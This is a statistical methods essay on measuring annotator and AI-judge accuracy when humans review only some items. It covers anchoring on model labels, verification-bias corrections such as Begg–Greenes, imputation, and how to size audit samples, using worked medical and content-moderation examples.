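Human errors can also lean in one direction. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four collections of summaries that humans had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to the source text. One unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful, but the human labels often behaved as if most sentences being right was enough. Five models checked the summaries sentence by sentence. In 2% to 40% of the summaries that humans had called faithful, depending on the collection, all five models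 rejected the same sentence. A manual review of 78 such sentences found that 61 were indeed unfaithful. (The review covered only rejected sentences, so the reviewer could probably guess the models' verdict.)

An adjudicator with this habit would tend to side with the more lenient annotator whenever a dispute was about one bad sentence in a long summary. The table's u and v would then differ, and the lenient annotator would look more accurate than it is.

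### What people do after seeing a model's answer

Many teams show the adjudicator the models' labels. This can cause anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this effect with 150 people who judged defendants' guilt from witness statements. A supposed AI system gave the right assessment in two cases and the wrong one in the third. In that third case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment before judging.

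Only 25 of the 150 people confirmed the wrong answer, and many others chose neither the AI's answer nor the correct one. The blog post *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* therefore overstates the result when it describes "blind agreement". Judging before seeing the AI's answer didn't protect the final decision. Once the judge-first group saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change it, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, not significantly better than the other group's 34.2% at the same step. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases also found that judgments were more accurate before exposure to a wrong assessment, and that the advantage disappeared afterwards. For an adjudication team, the label to keep is therefore the one the human gave before seeing the models' answers.

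Showing human reviewers a model's labels can greatly increase the model's measured accuracy. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers tag 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York, with five people per excerpt and a majority vote for each tag. Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had proposed. When the workers saw GPT-4's tags, this rose to 81–87%. The same GPT-4 tags had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. The tag for people who based vaccine decisions on data applied to 4 excerpts in the unassisted labels and 19 in the assisted ones.

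Anchoring also makes humans agree with each other. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's tags when they saw no suggestions and on 38% when the interface highlighted the tags in advance. High agreement between two adjudicators who both saw the models' labels is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

The work needed to reject an answer can also affect how many errors reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check values that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables of company emissions. People who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong values. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably, while bonus payments had no consistent effect.

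Reviewers do not reliably catch the worst mistakes. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people monitored an algorithm's estimates of how well others had performed on a task. They adjusted the estimates with the largest errors less often than those with smaller errors (60% versus 64%), and by smaller amounts.

All four experiments gave people one suggestion per question. An adjudicator who sees two conflicting labels may be less influenced by either, because the disagreement is visible. The adjudicator could still favour one label if the interface names the models, always lists the same model first or shows a more persuasive explanation from one of them.

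### Reviews that confirm the model's labels

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, studied why majority voting among AI-generated plans for disaster response sometimes picks a wrong plan. GPT-6 Astra Pro sorted 60 such cases by type of error. Three humans then examined every case with the model's label in view and confirmed all 60 labels. Chen and colleagues call this unanimous confirmation and decline to present it as independent agreement between annotators.

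In the one independent check, a separate program identified the same three plans that the model had labelled as equivalent to the correct plan except for the order of their steps. This supports the claim that the other 57 plans differed in substance, but it doesn't support how the model divided them into 35 wrong choices of tool and 22 wrong connections between steps.

In *HOLogicBench*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had one person review 64 of GPT-6 Astra's 320 annotations of reasoning errors. The reviewer agreed fully with 46, agreed partly with 18, and rejected none. The reviewer's own judgment of whether the reasoning contained a definite error matched the model's in 57 cases. Wu and colleagues write that these figures measure neither the annotations' accuracy nor agreement between independent humans. When the reviewer did not fully agree, they had to explain the discrepancy and suggest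 a correction. Similar extra work made Beck and colleagues' participants more accepting.

A comparison can give very different results when the human isn't asked to approve a label. For *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one person rated 105 chatbot responses, and the team then compared the ratings with the automated labels. The two matched on 72 responses. They matched on 35 of the 38 that the human labelled as complying with the request, but on only 5 of the 27 that the human labelled as safe help. The rating form left out the original prompts, so missing context may explain some of the mismatches. Still, a team that only asked someone to approve the labels might not have discovered the low agreement on safe help.

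### When neither label is right, or both are

Some adjudicators must pick one of the two labels in dispute. This does no harm on a yes-or-no question with a clear answer, but when there are more than two possible labels, it can hide cases where both annotators are wrong. If the rules had forced a choice in *Peerify*, the 26 claims on which the adjudicator rejected both labels would have counted as wins for one of the models. GPT-5-mini's lead of 22 items could then have become anything from a lead of 48 to a deficit of 4. The dataset would also have contained 26 more wrong labels.

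On other items, more than one label is reasonable. Two careful people may differ over whether a comment is toxic because the guidelines don't settle it. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate three things that a single human rating mixes together: which answers the rater finds reasonable, mistakes such as lapses of attention, and how the rater chooses when several answers seem reasonable. Humans and AI judges may make that last choice differently, so an AI judge can get a lower score without making an error.

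For example, suppose A and B disagree on 100 comments. Each is clearly right on 30, and either label is defensible for the other 40. If A and the adjudicator both label every doubtful comment toxic, the adjudicator will agree with A on 70 comments and with B on 30. A's 40-comment lead reflects only their shared tendency to label doubtful comments toxic.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by their approach. That figure applies to one dataset, but it shows that the question format can change which judge a team selects.

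Some teams avoid ambiguous items by scoring judges only where humans agree. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) had two biotechnology students rate 100 AI-written answers about health claims without knowing which system wrote them. The students agreed on 69 answers about whether the verdict was correct, on 56 about whether the evidence supported it, and on 48 about whether the answer was useful. Deka and Singh report results only for the answers on which the students agreed.

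Keeping only the answers on which the students agreed removes many of the hardest items. Of the 69 answers that remained, 13 (18.8%) had a correct verdict. Across all 100, the share could be from 13% to 44%, depending on the 31 that the students disputed. The filter can also make AI judges look better than they are. The students agreed least about usefulness, with a kappa of 0.155, yet two AI judges matched the students' shared usefulness ratings with kappas of 0.645 and 0.657. The judges may have been good at recognising useful answers, but the comparison left out the 52 answers whose usefulness was hardest to decide.

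Keeping disputed items with a single uncertain label isn't safe either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a finding by Elangovan and colleagues that uncertain labels can make a machine look as good as a human. If two humans agree only 70% of the time, a model that agrees with one of them 70% of the time seems to equal human performance, even if its errors are different and worse.

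### Keeping the judge out of its own reference labels

An AI judge can influence the human labels even when people first label everything blind. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tests whether models invent non-existent software. The team labelled 138 responses without seeing the AI judge's verdicts, then re-examined every response on which they disagreed with the judge. The reported agreement of 94% is with the revised labels. This is discrepant analysis with a human in place of the older test, so the re-examination could raise the judge's score but not lower it. Each label changed to match the judge added 0.7 percentage points to the agreement.

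Revising labels after seeing the model's judgments can still improve them. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which infers facts about speakers from what they say, annotators also made their own judgments before seeing the model's. The model's judgments then revealed cases they had missed, such as a remark implying that the speaker was vegetarian. A team can use the original blind labels to score the AI judge and the revised labels for training.

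Medical researchers try to avoid this circularity with a composite reference standard, which combines tests other than the one under evaluation, as the chlamydia study did with culture and PCR. An AI team could likewise combine a human's label with labels from models it isn't testing. The rule for combining results has to suit the tests, however. *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) analyses the common rule that a person is ill if any test is positive. Under this rule, each added test finds more true cases, but any test that sometimes gives false positives also adds false alarms.

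When positives are rare, false alarms soon outnumber correct detections. Suppose each test has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%, with conditionally independent errors. If a message counts as harmful when any of three tests flags it, the combined sensitivity is 97.3% and the specificity is 94.1%. In a set of 10,000 messages of which 200 are harmful, the three tests would flag about 195 harmful messages and 576 benign ones, so about three quarters of the "harmful" labels would be wrong. Schiller and colleagues also show that a new test can look more accurate than it is if its errors overlap with those of the composite, so leaving a judge out of the reference is not enough to prevent this bias if similar models remain in it.

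### Remedies and what they cost

Blind labelling, in which the human answers before seeing any model's label, removes anchoring and may take little extra time. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although the assisted workers also had to rate the suggestions. Blind ratings can also reveal bias in an AI judge. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an AI judge scored work that people had produced with GPT models 0.29 points higher on average than work produced with Claude models. Three humans who hadn't seen the judge's scores put the difference at 0.12.

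The problem is worse for long answers and complicated criteria. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that unaided people overlook information, interpret the same instructions differently and change their criteria as they go. It proposes that experts first list the facts a good answer needs, and that a model then search the answers for them. This makes the human's task easier, but the model's matching also needs checking.

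Letting adjudicators choose any label, including "neither", "both acceptable" and "cannot tell", takes almost no work to set up. But it leaves some items without a single reference label, so the team must decide in advance how to score them. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that rejecting both labels should take no more effort than accepting one.

A team can also have two people label each disagreement independently and a third settle any difference. If each is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the final label is wrong about 10% of the time. For the 240 disagreements in the first table, this takes about 557 readings, 2.3 times as many as with one adjudicator, and raises A's measured lead from 3.6 points to about 4.8. The benefit is smaller if the humans share a habit, such as accepting summaries that are mostly faithful.

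It is cheaper to have a second person relabel a random sample of the disagreements and use the results to estimate human error. If two people each err independently at rate e on a yes-or-no question, they disagree at rate D = 2e(1 − e), so

e = (1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2

If the two people disagree on 32 of 100 relabelled items, e is 20%. Dividing the measured lead of 3.6 points by 1 − 2e gives the true lead of 6 points. But with only 100 relabelled items, the uncertainty in the disagreement rate D alone means the true lead could be from about 4.9 to 8.5 points. The estimate of e is too low if the two people make the same mistakes, and too high if some items have two acceptable answers. The correction also assumes that the adjudicator favours neither annotator. Checking this requires more careful blind labels for a sample of each annotator's wins, which usually means paying experts for the items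 that take longest to judge.

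## Correcting the estimates with a random sample of agreements

If humans also label a random sample of the agreements, an analyst can estimate each annotator's accuracy without guessing how many errors the annotators share. The usual method for combining these labels with the reviewed disagreements comes from medicine. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published it in 1983 for tests that doctors follow up in only some patients.

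### The Begg–Greenes correction

The method has four steps:

1. Group the items by the pattern of labels that the annotators gave them.
2. In each group, calculate what share of the human-reviewed items is truly positive.
3. Multiply that share by the size of the whole group to estimate how many positives the group contains.
4. Calculate sensitivity and specificity from these estimated totals.

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, doctors verified every positive result but only 83 of the 830 negative ones, and 2 of those 83 patients were ill. Applying that rate to all 830 negatives gives 20 ill patients among them. The test correctly flagged another 80 ill patients, so the corrected sensitivity is 80 out of 100, or 80%, compared with 98% among the verified patients alone. The corrected specificity is 90%, compared with 47%, and both corrected figures match the true values.

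The same steps work for the two AI judges that labelled 10,000 messages. Suppose humans review all 236 disagreements, a random half of the messages that both judges flagged, and a random tenth of those that neither flagged.

| Group | Messages | Reviewed | Harmful among reviewed | Estimated harmful in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 218 | 109 | 60 | 120 |
| Only A flags | 118 | 118 | 20 | 20 |
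| Only B flags | 118 | 118 | 20 | 20 |
| Neither flags | 9,546 | 955 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,300 | 104 | 200 |

Judge A flagged the first two groups, which contain an estimated 140 of the 200 harmful messages, so its estimated sensitivity is 70%. Its specificity is 98.0% and its precision is 41.7%. All three estimates match the true values exactly because the samples contain the expected number of harmful messages. With three harmful messages among the 955 instead of four, the sensitivity estimate would be 74%, and with five it would be 67%.

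For any number of annotators, let N be the number of items in a group, m the number that humans reviewed, x the number of those that are truly positive, and p = x / m. Then

sensitivity of A = (sum of N × p over the groups that A marked positive) / (sum of N × p over all groups)

specificity of A = (sum of N × (1 − p) over the groups that A marked negative) / (sum of N × (1 − p) over all groups)

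Inverse-probability weighting, which survey statisticians have used since the 1950s, gives the same result. Each reviewed item gets a weight of N / m, the inverse of its chance of review. In the example, a reviewed disagreement counts once, a message that both judges flagged counts twice, and a message that neither flagged counts about ten times. The weighted number of harmful messages is 60 × 2 + 40 × 1 + 4 × 10, or 200 again.

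Weighting is convenient for large panels. Nine judges with two possible labels can produce 512 patterns, many with hardly any items, but only two are agreements. A team that reviews every disagreement therefore needs only three weights: a weight of 1 for all disagreements, a second weight for unanimous positives and a third for unanimous negatives.

### Why the sample has to be random

Step 2 assumes that within each group of items with the same pattern of labels, the reviewed and unreviewed items have the same mix of true labels. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Drawing the reviewed items at random from each group makes it true, apart from sampling error. The chance of review may differ between groups, as with the half and the tenth in the example, but within a group it must not depend on the true label. The assumption would probably fail if reviewers picked out the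 agreements that looked suspicious.

When humans review only the disagreements, two groups have no reviewed items. For those groups p is 0/0, so the formula is undefined.

An analyst can still get a number from the formula by misapplying it. Suppose an analyst evaluating A groups the messages by A's label alone. Both groups then contain reviewed messages. A flagged 336 messages, of which humans reviewed 118 and found 20 harmful. A cleared 9,664, of which humans also reviewed 118 and found 20 harmful. From these counts, the formula gives A a sensitivity of 3.4%, when the true figure is 70%.

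The 3.4% is the share of all messages that A flagged. The calculation fails because B's label decided which of A's flagged messages a human saw. Humans saw the messages that B cleared (17% harmful) and none of those that B also flagged (55% harmful). Any grouping has to include everything that influenced which items humans reviewed. In the literature screening by Wang and colleagues, humans also decided records on which either model reported less than 80% confidence, so a correction there would have to group records by confidence as well as by label.

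### A worked example with 800 definitive tests

Hawkins and colleagues apply the same idea to a medical test in a made-up example of 3,000 specimens. A laboratory compares a new test with an imperfect reference and runs a perfect third test on 200 specimens from each of the four groups.

| New test | Reference | Specimens | Third test run on | Third test positive | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
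| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 200 | 190 | 1,710 |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 200 | 80 | 240 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 200 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | | 3,000 | 800 | 330 | 2,040 |

The new test found an estimated 1,950 of the 2,040 positives, a sensitivity of 95.6%. If the reference alone were used to judge it, the test would appear to find 1,800 of 2,000, or 90%.

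If the laboratory had assumed the agreements were correct, it would have counted all 1,800 specimens in the first row as positive and none of the 400 in the last, for a total of 1,800 + 240 + 30 = 2,070 positives. The new test would seem to have missed only the 30 in the third row, giving it a sensitivity of 2,040/2,070, or 98.6%. Specificity varies much more between the three methods. It is 53.1% with the correction, 40% against the reference and 61.3% with the agreements assumed correct.

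In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) review methods for evaluating tests without a complete gold standard. They write that researchers still need to find out whether sampling the agreements removes enough of the bias in discrepant analysis. Their doubt is reasonable where the third test is imperfect, which is how they describe it.

When positives are rare, even small human errors can greatly distort the estimates. Suppose the humans who review the 10,000 messages catch every harmful one but wrongly call 1% of the benign ones harmful. Among the 955 messages that neither judge flagged, they would report about 13 or 14 harmful messages instead of 4. Scaling up would give 135 harmful messages instead of 40, and lower A's estimated sensitivity from 70% to about 48%. It is therefore worth having a second person confirm the few positives found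 among the unanimous negatives.

### How precise the corrected figure is

Hawkins and colleagues calculate the variance of the corrected sensitivity from the variances of the separate groups and the covariances between them. When the terms are collected, the result is

variance ≈ [ Σ c²w²p(1 − p)/m + (1/T) × Σ c²wp² ] / π²

Here Σ is the sum over the groups, T is the total number of items, w is a group's share of them, and π is the estimated prevalence. If S is the estimated sensitivity, c is 1 − S for the groups the annotator marked positive and −S for the rest. The first sum is the uncertainty from reviewing only m items in each group. The second arises because the dataset is a sample of all the items the annotator might label. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and the estimate plus or minus two standard errors is roughly a 95% confidence interval.

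An analyst who only wants to know how the annotators performed on this dataset can drop the second sum and multiply each term in the first by 1 − m/N. Groups that humans reviewed completely, such as the disagreements, then add no uncertainty.

Hawkins and colleagues report a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points using 800 third tests. A laboratory would need about 1,450 tests to match that error if it chose specimens at random from the whole set, so their design saves almost half the tests. The saving is larger than these figures suggest because they rounded heavily in intermediate steps. Without the rounding, the standard error is 0.57 points and the equivalent random sample is about 1,900.

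More than two thirds of the variance comes from the 400 specimens negative on both tests, although they are only 13% of the total. The 600 positive only on the new test contribute less than 1%, so the laboratory could have moved some of its third tests from them to the group negative on both.

Real studies can depend even more heavily on a few cases. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) analyzes data from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Only 471 of them then had angiography, the definitive test for coronary artery disease.

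| Scan result | Patients | Had angiography | Diseased among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,423 | 427 | 195 |
| Negative | 1,265 | 44 | 5 |

Among the 471 patients alone, the scan's sensitivity is 97.5% and its specificity is 14.4%. The Begg–Greenes correction changes these to 81.9% and 59.2%. The corrected sensitivity has a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 93%, and about 98% of its variance comes from the 44 patients with negative scans. Five of those 44 have the disease, and each of the five represents about 29 patients in the corrected estimate.

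### One biopsy for 221 men

The PROSTAGRAM study, a trial of prostate cancer screening, is an extreme case of this kind of scaling. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analysed 403 men who each had an MRI scan, an ultrasound and a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). The study offered a biopsy to all 182 men with at least one positive result, of whom 165 had the biopsy and 17 withdrew first.

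Missing at random is a plausible assumption for the 17 men who left. They knew that at least one of their tests was positive but not which one, and they resembled the men who stayed. By the corrected estimate, about two of them had significant cancer, which raises the total from 16 to 18.

The other 221 men were negative on all three tests, and no biopsies were planned for them. One had a biopsy anyway because software that separately read the MRI scans had flagged a lesion. The published total of 18 cancers implies that his biopsy found no significant cancer, because in that case the formula counts none among the other 220.

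If his biopsy had found cancer, the formula would have counted all 221 men as having it. The estimated total would have been about 239 cancers instead of 18, and the estimated sensitivity of MRI would have fallen from 88% to about 7%. With one reviewed case, the estimated share of men with cancer can only be 0% or 100%. A single clear biopsy is weak evidence for 0%, because it would occur half the time even if half of the men in the group had cancer.

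Day and colleagues note that the method needs at least one verified man in this group and say it is therefore valid for their data. It does produce an estimate, but the confidence interval for MRI's sensitivity, 69% to 100%, leaves out most of the uncertainty. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing new datasets at random from the existing one, and every copy of this man has the same negative biopsy. He was also not chosen at random, because the software had flagged his scan as suspicious. He was presumably more likely to have cancer than the other 220 men, so his result is somewhat reassuring, but the formula can't account for that.

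The corrected specificity is much more reliable than the corrected sensitivity. For MRI, specificity rises from 50.7% to 78.9%, mainly because the correction includes the 220 men without a biopsy, most of whom were surely healthy. If ten of them had significant cancer, specificity would still be about 78%, but sensitivity would drop to about 57%.

### Multiple imputation

Day and colleagues recommend a different method, multiple imputation. It fills in each missing true label with a random draw based on the label's estimated probability, calculates sensitivity and specificity from the completed dataset, and repeats this many times. The average of these results is the final estimate, and the variation between the completed datasets widens the confidence interval.

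In *Multiple Imputation for Correcting Verification Bias*, Harel and Zhou (2005) argued that imputation performs much better than Begg–Greenes. One of their examples was a breast cancer test on 900 women. Of the 67 women with a positive result, 37 had their diagnosis verified, and 26 of those had cancer. Of the 833 with a negative result, 51 had theirs verified, and 7 of those had cancer. The estimated sensitivity was 28% with Begg–Greenes and 71% or 72% with Harel and Zhou's five versions of imputation.

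Scaling up gives about 47 cancers that the test found and 114 that it missed, a sensitivity of 29%, which supports the lower figure. De Groot, Janssen and colleagues (2008), in *Multiple imputation to correct for partial verification bias revisited*, showed that the two methods give similar results and that a computational error had caused the gap. In *Correction* (2008), Harel and Zhou explained that their code had added up columns instead of rows, so the figures they had reported as sensitivity were positive predictive values (precision). Their corrected imputation estimates of sensitivity are 29% to 30%.

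A later comparison, *Correcting for partial verification bias* (2011), used data on 1,292 patients from a study of deep vein thrombosis and deleted some of their reference results in various ways. Both methods recovered the right accuracy when the reason for the missing results was known. The paper recommends imputation when the reason is complex or unknown, because imputation can more easily use other information about the patients. A team that draws its own audit sample knows exactly why results are missing, so it has little need for imputation.

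Harel and Zhou maintained that their main conclusions still held because they came from simulations. Alonzo considers it difficult to draw conclusions from that work because of its computational errors. But one weakness of Begg–Greenes suggested by the simulations is easy to confirm. In the simulation based on the breast cancer study, 3% of 900 women are ill, the test finds 30% of the cancers, and doctors verify 6% of the negatives. On average, they would verify only about one of the 19 women whose cancer the test missed. In roughly a third of such studies, they would verify none of them, and the estimated sensitivity would be 100%.

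The same can happen with AI judges. If humans reviewed 200 instead of 955 of the 9,546 messages that neither judge flagged, the sample would contain no harmful message about 43% of the time. In those cases, A's estimated sensitivity would be 87.5%. Imputation makes the problem less severe because its prior distribution keeps the estimated share of harmful messages above zero. But with so few harmful messages reviewed, the result depends heavily on the choice of prior.

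### Doubly robust estimates

Other methods also use information beyond the annotators' labels, such as an item's topic, its length or the annotators' confidence. Imputation uses a model that predicts the item's true label from this information, while inverse-probability weighting uses a model that predicts whether humans review the item. Alonzo describes doubly robust estimators, which use both models and give the right answer in large samples if either model is correct.

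The corrected estimate is the predicted number of positives plus the prediction errors found in the reviewed items, each weighted by the inverse of the item's chance of review. For example, suppose a model predicts 30 harmful messages among the 9,546 that neither judge flagged, including 3 among the 955 that humans reviewed. The humans found 4, one more than predicted. About one in ten of these messages was reviewed, so that error is multiplied by ten, and the estimate for the group is about 30 + 10 = 40.

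With a random audit, the chance of review is known exactly, so the estimate doesn't depend on good predictions, though better predictions make it more precise. If an analyst uses only the label patterns and estimates a separate share of positives for each one, then imputing those shares, weighting and doubly robust estimation all give the same result as Begg–Greenes. The methods can differ when the analyst adds other information or has too many patterns to estimate each share separately and needs a model. In the heart scan data, adding the patient's age group raised the Begg–Greenes estimate of sensitivity from 81.9% to 84.0%, a small change compared with the width of the confidence interval.

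### Why a model cannot stand in for the missing reviews

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues count 48 methods for correcting estimates when only some patients get the definitive test. None can estimate how often the agreements are wrong if nobody has checked any. Weighting and doubly robust estimators would both have to divide by a review probability of zero. Imputation can produce a number, but only from the imputation model's assumptions.

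Suppose three judges label a set of messages and humans review only the disagreements. Of the messages that exactly one judge flagged, 10% are harmful (odds of 1 to 9). Of those that two judges flagged, 50% are harmful (odds of 1 to 1), so the second flag multiplies the odds by nine. A standard regression gives every flag the same effect on the odds, so for messages with no flags it predicts odds of 1 to 81, or 1.2%. If there are 9,000 such messages, it predicts about 110 harmful ones.

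That prediction cannot be tested on the reviewed messages. It would be correct if the judges' errors were conditionally independent, but AI models share far more errors than independence would produce. With two judges, even this calculation is impossible, because every disagreement has exactly one flag. Latent class models, which also infer the true labels from the pattern of annotator labels, need similar assumptions.

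Day and colleagues' imputation model works the same way. It estimates the cancer rate among men with three negative tests largely from men with one or more positive tests, and it assumes that each test has the same effect on the odds regardless of the other tests' results. Day and colleagues found no significant departures from this assumption, but with only 16 cancers, their check could easily have missed a departure. The model estimates 19 cancers in total and a sensitivity of 82% for MRI, compared with 88% from Begg–Greenes.

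Arifin and Yusof mention a method for studies in which nobody with a negative result gets the definitive test. It relies on a prior estimate of prevalence. The method is useful if that estimate comes from good outside data, but a team labelling a new dataset rarely has such data.

### When the choice of items depends on the truth

If humans choose which agreements to review, or review the ones that users complain about, they may see more of the errors than a random sample would contain. Zhou extended the Begg–Greenes method in 1993 to cover this case. An analyst has to specify, for each group, how many times more likely humans are to review a truly positive item than a truly negative one. If this ratio is k, the estimated share of positives in the group becomes

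x / (x + k × (m − x))

A ratio of 1 in every group gives the Begg–Greenes estimate. The ratio is normally unknown, so analysts try a range of values. In the example, humans reviewed 955 of the messages that neither judge flagged and found 4 harmful ones. If they were twice as likely to review a harmful message as a benign one, the whole group contains about 20 harmful messages and A's sensitivity is 78%. If they were half as likely, it contains about 80 and A's sensitivity is 58%.

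Researchers can also try to estimate the ratio from the data with more elaborate models. Arifin and Yusof fit one to the heart scan results and get a sensitivity of 71.2%, about 11 points below the Begg–Greenes estimate. Both models reproduce the observed counts almost exactly, so the counts can't show which is right. Arifin and Yusof's model also implies that, among patients with a positive scan, about 21% of those with the disease had angiography, compared with 47% of those without it. This is odd because doctors would normally be more likely to send the sicker patients, which would make the true sensitivity higher than the Begg–Greenes estimate. *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* describes the assumptions behind such adjustments as "ultimately uncheckable" and proposes reporting the full range of possible results instead, much like the ranges given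 earlier for judge A.

A random audit sample avoids this problem only if humans label every item in it. Suppose they skip 20 of the 955 messages because they can't decide, and find 4 harmful ones among the rest. If none of the skipped messages is harmful, A's estimated sensitivity is 70%. If all 20 are harmful, the group contains about 240 harmful messages and the estimate falls to 35%. The skipped messages are only 2% of the sample, but they may well be the hardest for both judges to classify.

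## How many agreements to check and what such checks have found

Auditing a random sample of the agreements makes an unbiased estimate possible, but if the sample is small, the estimate can be too imprecise to use. Its precision depends on how the team divides its reviews between agreements and disagreements and, when positives are rare, on how many missed positives the reviewers happen to find.

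### Dividing the reviews between groups

Survey statisticians have a standard rule for dividing a fixed budget. To estimate a total as precisely as possible, the number of items that humans review in each group should be proportional to

group size × √(p(1 − p)) / √(cost of one review)

where p is the share of the group that is truly positive. The term √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of the true label. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the items are positive and falls to zero when all items have the same label. A group therefore needs more reviews if it is large, if its true labels are mixed and if reviews are cheap.

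In the 10,000-message example, humans already review all 236 disagreements. If every review costs the same, the rule divides the remaining work as follows.

| Group | Messages | Standard deviation | Size × standard deviation | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 218 | 0.497 | 108 | 15% |
| Neither flags | 9,546 | 0.065 | 617 | 85% |

A budget of 1,218 reviews would cover 182 of the 218 messages that both judges flagged and 1,036 of those that neither flagged. Reviewing all 218 and 1,000 of those that neither flagged is simpler and gives a similar split. If the team cares only about judge A's sensitivity, the share of reviews for messages that neither flagged rises to 93%, because missed positives affect sensitivity most.

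The team has to guess p in advance, perhaps from a small pilot. The guess should err on the high side, because if it were zero, the group would get no reviews.

The simpler plan takes 1,454 reviews, including the disagreements. It estimates A's sensitivity with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, compared with 7.9 for reviewing 1,454 messages drawn at random from the whole dataset. The gain is larger for accuracy, where the standard error falls from 0.38 points to 0.18.

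### The problem of few missed positives

The 1,000 sampled messages that neither judge flagged should contain about four harmful ones, but the number could easily be two or eight by chance. Each harmful message found in the sample represents about 9.5 among all the messages that neither judge flagged.

| Harmful messages found in the 1,000 | Estimated harmful in the group | A's estimated sensitivity | A's estimated accuracy |
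|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 19 | 78% | 97.6% |
| 4 | 38 | 71% | 97.5% |
| 8 | 76 | 59% | 97.1% |

About one audit in five would find two or fewer, and about one in twenty would find eight or more. Even a team that found four would have a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of roughly 54% to 82%. To estimate sensitivity to within 5 points, humans would have to read more than 4,000 of the 9,546 messages. Accuracy hardly changes, so a team that only needs to estimate accuracy can use a much smaller audit.

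Corrected estimates in medical research can also depend on a few cases. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a made-up example in which 500 patients have a cancer scan. The scan is normal in 400, of whom 40 have a biopsy. If five of those biopsies find cancer, the scan's corrected sensitivity is 57%. It would be 77% with two cancers, 87% with one and 100% with none.

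They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, a tenth of them ill. The test's true AUC, the probability that it gives an ill person a higher score than a healthy one, was set at 0.75. Doctors verified 10% of the participants, mostly those with high scores. Over 2,000 repetitions, the corrected AUC averaged 0.758, so the correction removed nearly all the bias. But the middle 95% of the results ran from 0.577 to 0.860, compared with 0.728 to 0.774 when doctors verified everyone. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

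Verifying more people didn't help when most of the extra people had high scores. In another simulation, doctors verified 60% of the participants but hardly anyone with a low score, and the intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. When they verified 10% but spread the checks more evenly, the figure rose to 93%. Similarly, a team using AI labels can review thousands of disagreements and still know little about sensitivity.

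Cronin and Vickers found the problem in published work too. A study of 435 women reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a self-collected test for human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer. None of the women who tested negative and then had the definitive examination was ill. One such case would have lowered the sensitivity to 70%. A much larger study of heart scans had 32 missed cases and a corrected sensitivity of 65%, which would have changed by only about 3 points with 25 or 40 missed cases. To find 32 missed messages in the running example, humans would have to read about 7,600 of the 9,546.

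### Errors in the audit labels

A larger audit doesn't remove the reviewers' own errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that if analysts treat fallible human labels as the truth, they measure a judge's agreement with the human, not its accuracy. Known human error rates allow a correction, provided that the human's errors and the judge's are conditionally independent. For the share of positives in one group, it is

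corrected share = (reported share − f) / (h − f)

where h is the share of true positives that the reviewers recognise and f is the share of true negatives that they wrongly call positive.

This formula needs a very accurate value of f when positives are rare. If reviewers catch every harmful message but wrongly call 1% of benign ones harmful, they will report about 14 among the 1,000. With the correct f of 1%, the formula gives the correct total of 40 for the group. If the team believes that f is 0.8%, the corrected total is 59 and A's estimated sensitivity is 64%. If it believes that f is 1.2%, the total is 21 and the estimated sensitivity is 77%.

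Humans seem to be more consistent on items where the models agree. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a set of riddles from many cultures, two people marked models' answers as right or wrong. They disagreed on 27% of the answers that divided two AI judges, which is 8.4 times their rate of about 3% on answers where the judges agreed. In the running example, only 0.4% of the messages that neither judge flagged are harmful. If two people reviewed those messages and disagreed at the same 3% rate, their disagreements would outnumber the harmful messages by almost eight to one.

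### When the audit finds no errors

Even if an audit of agreed labels finds no errors, some may remain. If a share p of the agreed labels is wrong, the probability that a random sample of m contains no errors is about (1 − p)^m. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/m, so a team that finds no errors in m reviews can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/m, a result known as the rule of three.

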